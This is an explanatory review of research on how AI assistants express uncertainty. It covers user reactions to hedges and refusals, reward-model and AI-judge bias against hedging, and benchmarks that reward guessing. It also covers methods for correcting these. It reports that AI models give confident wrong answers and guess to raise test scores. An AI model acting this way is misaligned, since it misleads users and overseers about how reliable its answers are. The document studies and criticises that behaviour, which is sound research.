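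People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. They rated false answers 0.82 points out of 5 less accurate than true ones, yet gave them satisfaction scores roughly one and a half points higher than refusals. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as "I found conflicting information", raised this to 1.91 when the AI refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times.

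The refusals did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users didn't see refusing as a sign of care. But refusing didn't make the AI more reliable in this experiment. Refusals replaced true and false answers equally, so half the answers it did give were false however often it refused. A fairer test would use an AI that refused mainly when it would have been wrong, and let users discover this.

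A refusal, unlike a hedged answer, also gives the user no information, so the low ratings may be a reaction to that more than to the doubt. A third group that saw "I'm not sure, but" followed by an answer would have helped to separate the two effects.

Refusals seemed to lower users' opinion of the individual responses more than their opinion of the AI. Overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the AIs that did. These people were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so a confident assistant may be most likely to mislead the users who are most attracted to it.

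### Whether users come back

None of these studies recorded whether people returned to an assistant or switched to another, and there seems to be no published evidence on how expressing doubt affects either. The closest results are about intentions, and they differ. In Kim's experiment, first-person doubt made people want to use the system less. Nahar's overall rating showed no difference, but it averaged a question about future use with 12 others, so a drop in intentions alone would barely have changed it.

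In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 AI answers and users' replies to them, taken from real conversations that users had shared or agreed to release. They used another AI model to sort the replies. Some users accepted the answer and moved on, some checked it ("Are you sure?") and some challenged it ("That's wrong").

Users were slightly more likely to check answers with uncertain wording. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher than for other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users checked answers with uncertain wording more often but challenged them less. These are correlations, and assistants may use uncertain wording more often on hard questions, where users would question the answer anyway.

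These records can't show whether people leave when an assistant expresses doubt. The data cover only people who replied, so they miss anyone who read an uncertain answer and switched to another assistant.

An AI company could test this directly by randomly giving some users an assistant that hedges its least reliable answers and others one that doesn't, then comparing how many still use each after several months. The result could differ from the intentions people report after one session. Kim's participants rated the system before the researchers told them that some of its answers might have been wrong. Regular users would discover some of the errors themselves, and in the experiments on human advisers, confidence began to count against the speaker once people discovered errors.

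## How user preferences can train assistants to sound confident

AI companies train their assistants partly on people's choices between answers. If people even slightly prefer answers without hedges, training can make an assistant sound more confident to everyone, including users who would have welcomed the hedges. Tests that count only right answers can also have this effect, without any input from users.

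### From a choice to a tone

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The company trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

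Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual way to fit a reward model. It assumes that the chance of people choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally correct and differ only in that one begins "I'm not sure, but". If raters choose the plain answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

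$$R_{\text{plain}} - R_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

The third step normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant, with a weight called $\beta$. The best possible result under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a plain answer rise by a factor of

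$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

An assistant that used to hedge half the time would now hedge in about one of every 59 answers, even though raters preferred the hedged answer 40% of the time. The table shows how this result depends on the raters' preferences and on $\beta$.

| Raters choose the plain answer | Plain answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
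|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the assistant matches the raters' preference, and a weaker penalty exaggerates it. In the wet-bias model, viewers' lopsided resentment multiplied a forecaster's odds only once, whereas here training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

The calculation assumes that raters' choices follow the formula, that the reward model fits them exactly, that the preference is the same for every question and that training continues until it reaches the best result. Real training may stop well before then. Real answers also differ in much more than tone, so a strong preference for accuracy could outweigh a weak dislike of hedges.

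It also matters whether raters can check the answers. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong may prefer a hedged version, and the reward model could then learn to favour hedges on wrong answers. The illustration applies best to questions that raters can't check, where an honest hedge would help users most.

### Do raters dislike hedges?

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets in which raters had chosen between paired texts, looking for expressions of doubt and certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So raters seemed to dislike expressions of doubt without particularly liking expressions of certainty.

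In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would turn even odds between a plain and a hedged answer into about 6 to 1 in favor of the plain one. But hedged answers may also be worse in other ways, because the model that produced them may have had less information to give. We can't tell from these counts how much of the difference was due to the hedge itself.

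Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on these datasets. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. Taken literally, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but they chose it far less often. The test replies also seem to have been only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the size of the gap may not apply to complete answers.

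The same researchers compared OpenAI models from successive stages of training. The original GPT-3 model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than expressions of certainty. The version trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. This fits the explanation, although the models are now several generations old and may have differed in other ways.

### Newer reward models

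*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of five reward models, which held the answer constant and changed only the wording. Four of the models were close to the best available, and the fifth was the older one that Zhou's group had tested. Each model scored right and wrong answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

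A good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. All five reward models tended to score unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. An assistant trained on these scores could get a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

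The opening in this test expressed first-person doubt, the kind that most reduces trust in human advisers. Stating confidence as a number may not avoid the penalty. Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models rated answers with scores of 7 to 10 higher than answers with scores of 0 to 3, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. They saw the same pattern in a model trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

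It is reasonable for a reward model to give a good answer a lower score for expressing low confidence, but the reward models also gave bad answers higher scores for expressing high confidence.

### When an AI does the grading

Language models now often grade other models' answers because they are cheaper than human graders. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedging in an answer affects its grade. Five models were given reference answers and judged whether answers to factual questions were correct. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

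| AI judge | Plain answer | Same answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The smallest Llama model rejected about half of the correct answers when they included a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, but the results for GPT-4o show that a more capable judge can still be affected by hedges. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so a judge may have treated the reply as a refusal and ignored the answer.

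People did much better at the same task. Nine annotators judged samples of 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. They had to say whether an answer was right, not which of two they preferred, so this result is consistent with the evidence that raters dislike hedges. Asking raters to check the facts may therefore produce less biased data than asking which answer they like.

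The bias of AI judges can also distort comparisons between assistants. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone, the share fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that the more candid assistant was much worse. These judges are all old, and newer ones may be less biased.

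### Tests that reward guessing

Even a fair grader can encourage overconfidence if it counts only right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank, so students who are unsure of an answer guess because a guess might earn a mark.

A model will always get some questions that it has too little information to answer. Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

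Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 70. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gives users about 30 wrong answers and the first gives none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average from answering if

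$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > t.$$

With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2 points and should say "I don't know". In the example above, the guesser would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the model that abstained would still score 60.

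Ordinary scoring sets the threshold $t$ to zero, so answering raises a model's expected score however unlikely the answer is to be right. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, and no fixed number in a test can suit every use. But a stated threshold at least lets a model adjust, and the same test can use several.

### How much each cause explains

Preference training and right-or-wrong scoring should affect an assistant differently. Right-or-wrong scoring discourages "I don't know", which can explain why an assistant guesses. It can't explain why the assistant leaves out "probably", because a grader that checks only correctness gives "It's Canberra" and "It's probably Canberra" the same mark. Preference training can discourage "probably" and also "I don't know", since the people in Nahar's experiment rated refusals even lower than false answers. The two kinds of scoring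 differ less when an AI judge marks down hedged answers, because a test meant to measure correctness then also penalizes tone.

The best evidence that biased rewards cause overconfidence comes from experiments that correct the rewards. Leng and colleagues first showed that models gave themselves higher confidence scores after preference training than before it. They then corrected the reward model used in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced one model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training. Its accuracy also rose by 2.73 points.

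*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training three small models with various rewards. A reward for correctness alone tended to produce more overconfident models than rewards based on the Brier score, which gave good calibration. No raters took part in this training, but two of the three models had "Instruct" in their names, meaning that their makers had already trained them to follow instructions. That earlier training may have made them overconfident. If so, a reward that ignores stated confidence would have left the problem in place rather than created it.

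Other results show that models don't simply start out describing their doubts accurately and then lose that ability in training. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, harmed the calibration of internal measures. But it consistently improved the calibration of the confidence that models stated in words or numbers.

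None of these studies separates the two causes well enough to show how much of an assistant's overconfidence each explains. An experiment could separate them by training copies of one model in four ways, with biased or corrected preference rewards, and with or without a penalty for wrong answers. Researchers would then need to count separately how often each copy failed to hedge when it should have and how often it failed to refuse when it should have.

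### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they trained the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. The model learned to rate the high-confidence copy higher when people had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence copy higher when they had rejected it.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. Let $\hat r$ be an answer's score without any stated confidence, $\bar r$ the recent average score, and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The assistant receives

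$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

If an answer scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating none removes one. If it scores one point below average, the effects are reversed. An assistant therefore no longer gains by sounding sure of everything. But both methods rely on people's preferences or the reward model's score to tell good answers from bad, so they will still reward confidence in an error that raters find convincing.

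Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They recorded each model's internal activity for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, calculated the average difference, and removed that component before the model gave its score. The corrected models scored plain wording higher when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording higher when they had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

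A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence worked less consistently. It doubled one reward model's ability to match confidence to correctness, but in two others, removing the whole component discarded useful information and made the match worse. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show whether the corrections would lead an assistant to express doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

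### Training hedges to match internal confidence

Developers can also train a model's hedging directly. This requires an estimate of the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually get by asking it the same question several times. If six of ten answers agree and the other four contradict them, the model's internal confidence in the common answer is about 60%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, estimated the model's confidence in each answer and added a matching phrase. They used "likely" for confidence between 55% and 70%, and "possible" for confidence between 40% and 55%. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers.

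The faithfulness score measures how closely an answer's apparent certainty matches the model's internal confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The training raised the score of a model called OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions about obscure facts. Just asking the original model to express its uncertainty gave a score of 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

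Some of the faithful answers would confuse a user. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This was the model's best guess, given with low confidence, but a reader would naturally take it as a statement about who did not direct the film. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express the same odds more clearly.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards instead of examples in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The models wrote a confidence score after each sentence and received a higher reward when it matched their internal confidence. They also predicted how well their scores would match, and training gave extra weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate. Other parts of the reward covered correctness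 and calibration, so a model couldn't earn a high reward just by matching its internal confidence. Another language model then turned the scores into hedges in ordinary language.

The table shows average faithfulness in words across ten datasets. Liu and colleagues gave the three commercial models a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
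| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

The small models expressed their internal uncertainty more accurately than much larger commercial models, but they still got far more answers wrong. In Murphy's terms, the training improved consistency, the match between what a forecaster believes and says, more than quality. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten still counts as faithful if it expresses certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal confidence was a much better guide to whether its answers were right than the trained Llama's, with a Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.26 (lower is better).

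Qwen's faithfulness in numerical scores was 0.83 with the bonus for accurate self-prediction and 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Llama the gain was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.84, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave a better Brier score.

Neither group tested whether users would reward these assistants. People preferred Liu and colleagues' hedged text to text from Eikema's method in about 95% or more of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But both versions expressed doubt, so people never chose between a hedged answer and a plain one. Later training on ordinary user preferences might remove the hedges again.

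### What current models' hedges mean

An assistant's hedges could be useful even if it used words differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. A regular user might learn that one assistant's "perhaps" means 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each dataset, the paper calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used each hedging phrase.

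The phrases' meanings shifted from one subject area to another. When the researchers used a phrase's average on one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions from that dataset, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions from other datasets, it was 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its phrases all had similar averages, which makes small errors more likely and the phrases less informative.

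Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across datasets, but in several cases this was mainly because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged answers. Users of such a model can learn something from whether it hedges, but little from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly".

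Part of the problem may be that assistants lack skill at putting probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of numerical predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrases when they saw the same numbers again, but the phrases didn't reliably follow the size of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the exact summary figures did not solve this.

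The certainty task may have been too strict. For predictions near 50%, the standard deviation ranged from about 1.6 percentage points in the narrowest sets to about 7 in the widest. A sensible adviser might call all of them fairly certain, but the scoring penalised models for using only a few of the available phrases. The likelihood results are more worrying because the true values ran from 5% to 95%.

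Asking an assistant for a percentage may not help. In Terranova and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the numbers models stated were worse calibrated than their verbal hedges. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, but users don't normally see these. People think better of an adviser who gives "a 57% chance" than of one who says "I am not sure", so an assistant that states percentages could gain trust by expressing its confidence in the least reliable way.

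The same hedge can also convey different levels of confidence in different languages. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how confident various phrases sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than speakers of most of the other languages, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. An assistant tuned to hedge well in English could therefore mislead people who use it in another language. The models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

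These studies cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better. The studies also measure different things, so their results can't be combined to rank assistants by honesty.

### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company asks them to be honest and transparent and to express uncertainty, and it relies on their judgment in situations the rules don't cover.

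Honesty rules out pretending to be certain, but it doesn't determine how sure an assistant should be before it answers without a hedge. At 90% confidence, a plain answer may be fine for a pub quiz but reckless for a drug dose. A model can use its judgment to allow for such differences, but training shapes that judgment, and a biased reward model could teach it to leave out the doubt in both cases. The confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests would make the assistant's behavior easier to check. If a developer said that its assistant should give plain answers only when it is at least 90% sure, outsiders could collect those answers and count how many were wrong.
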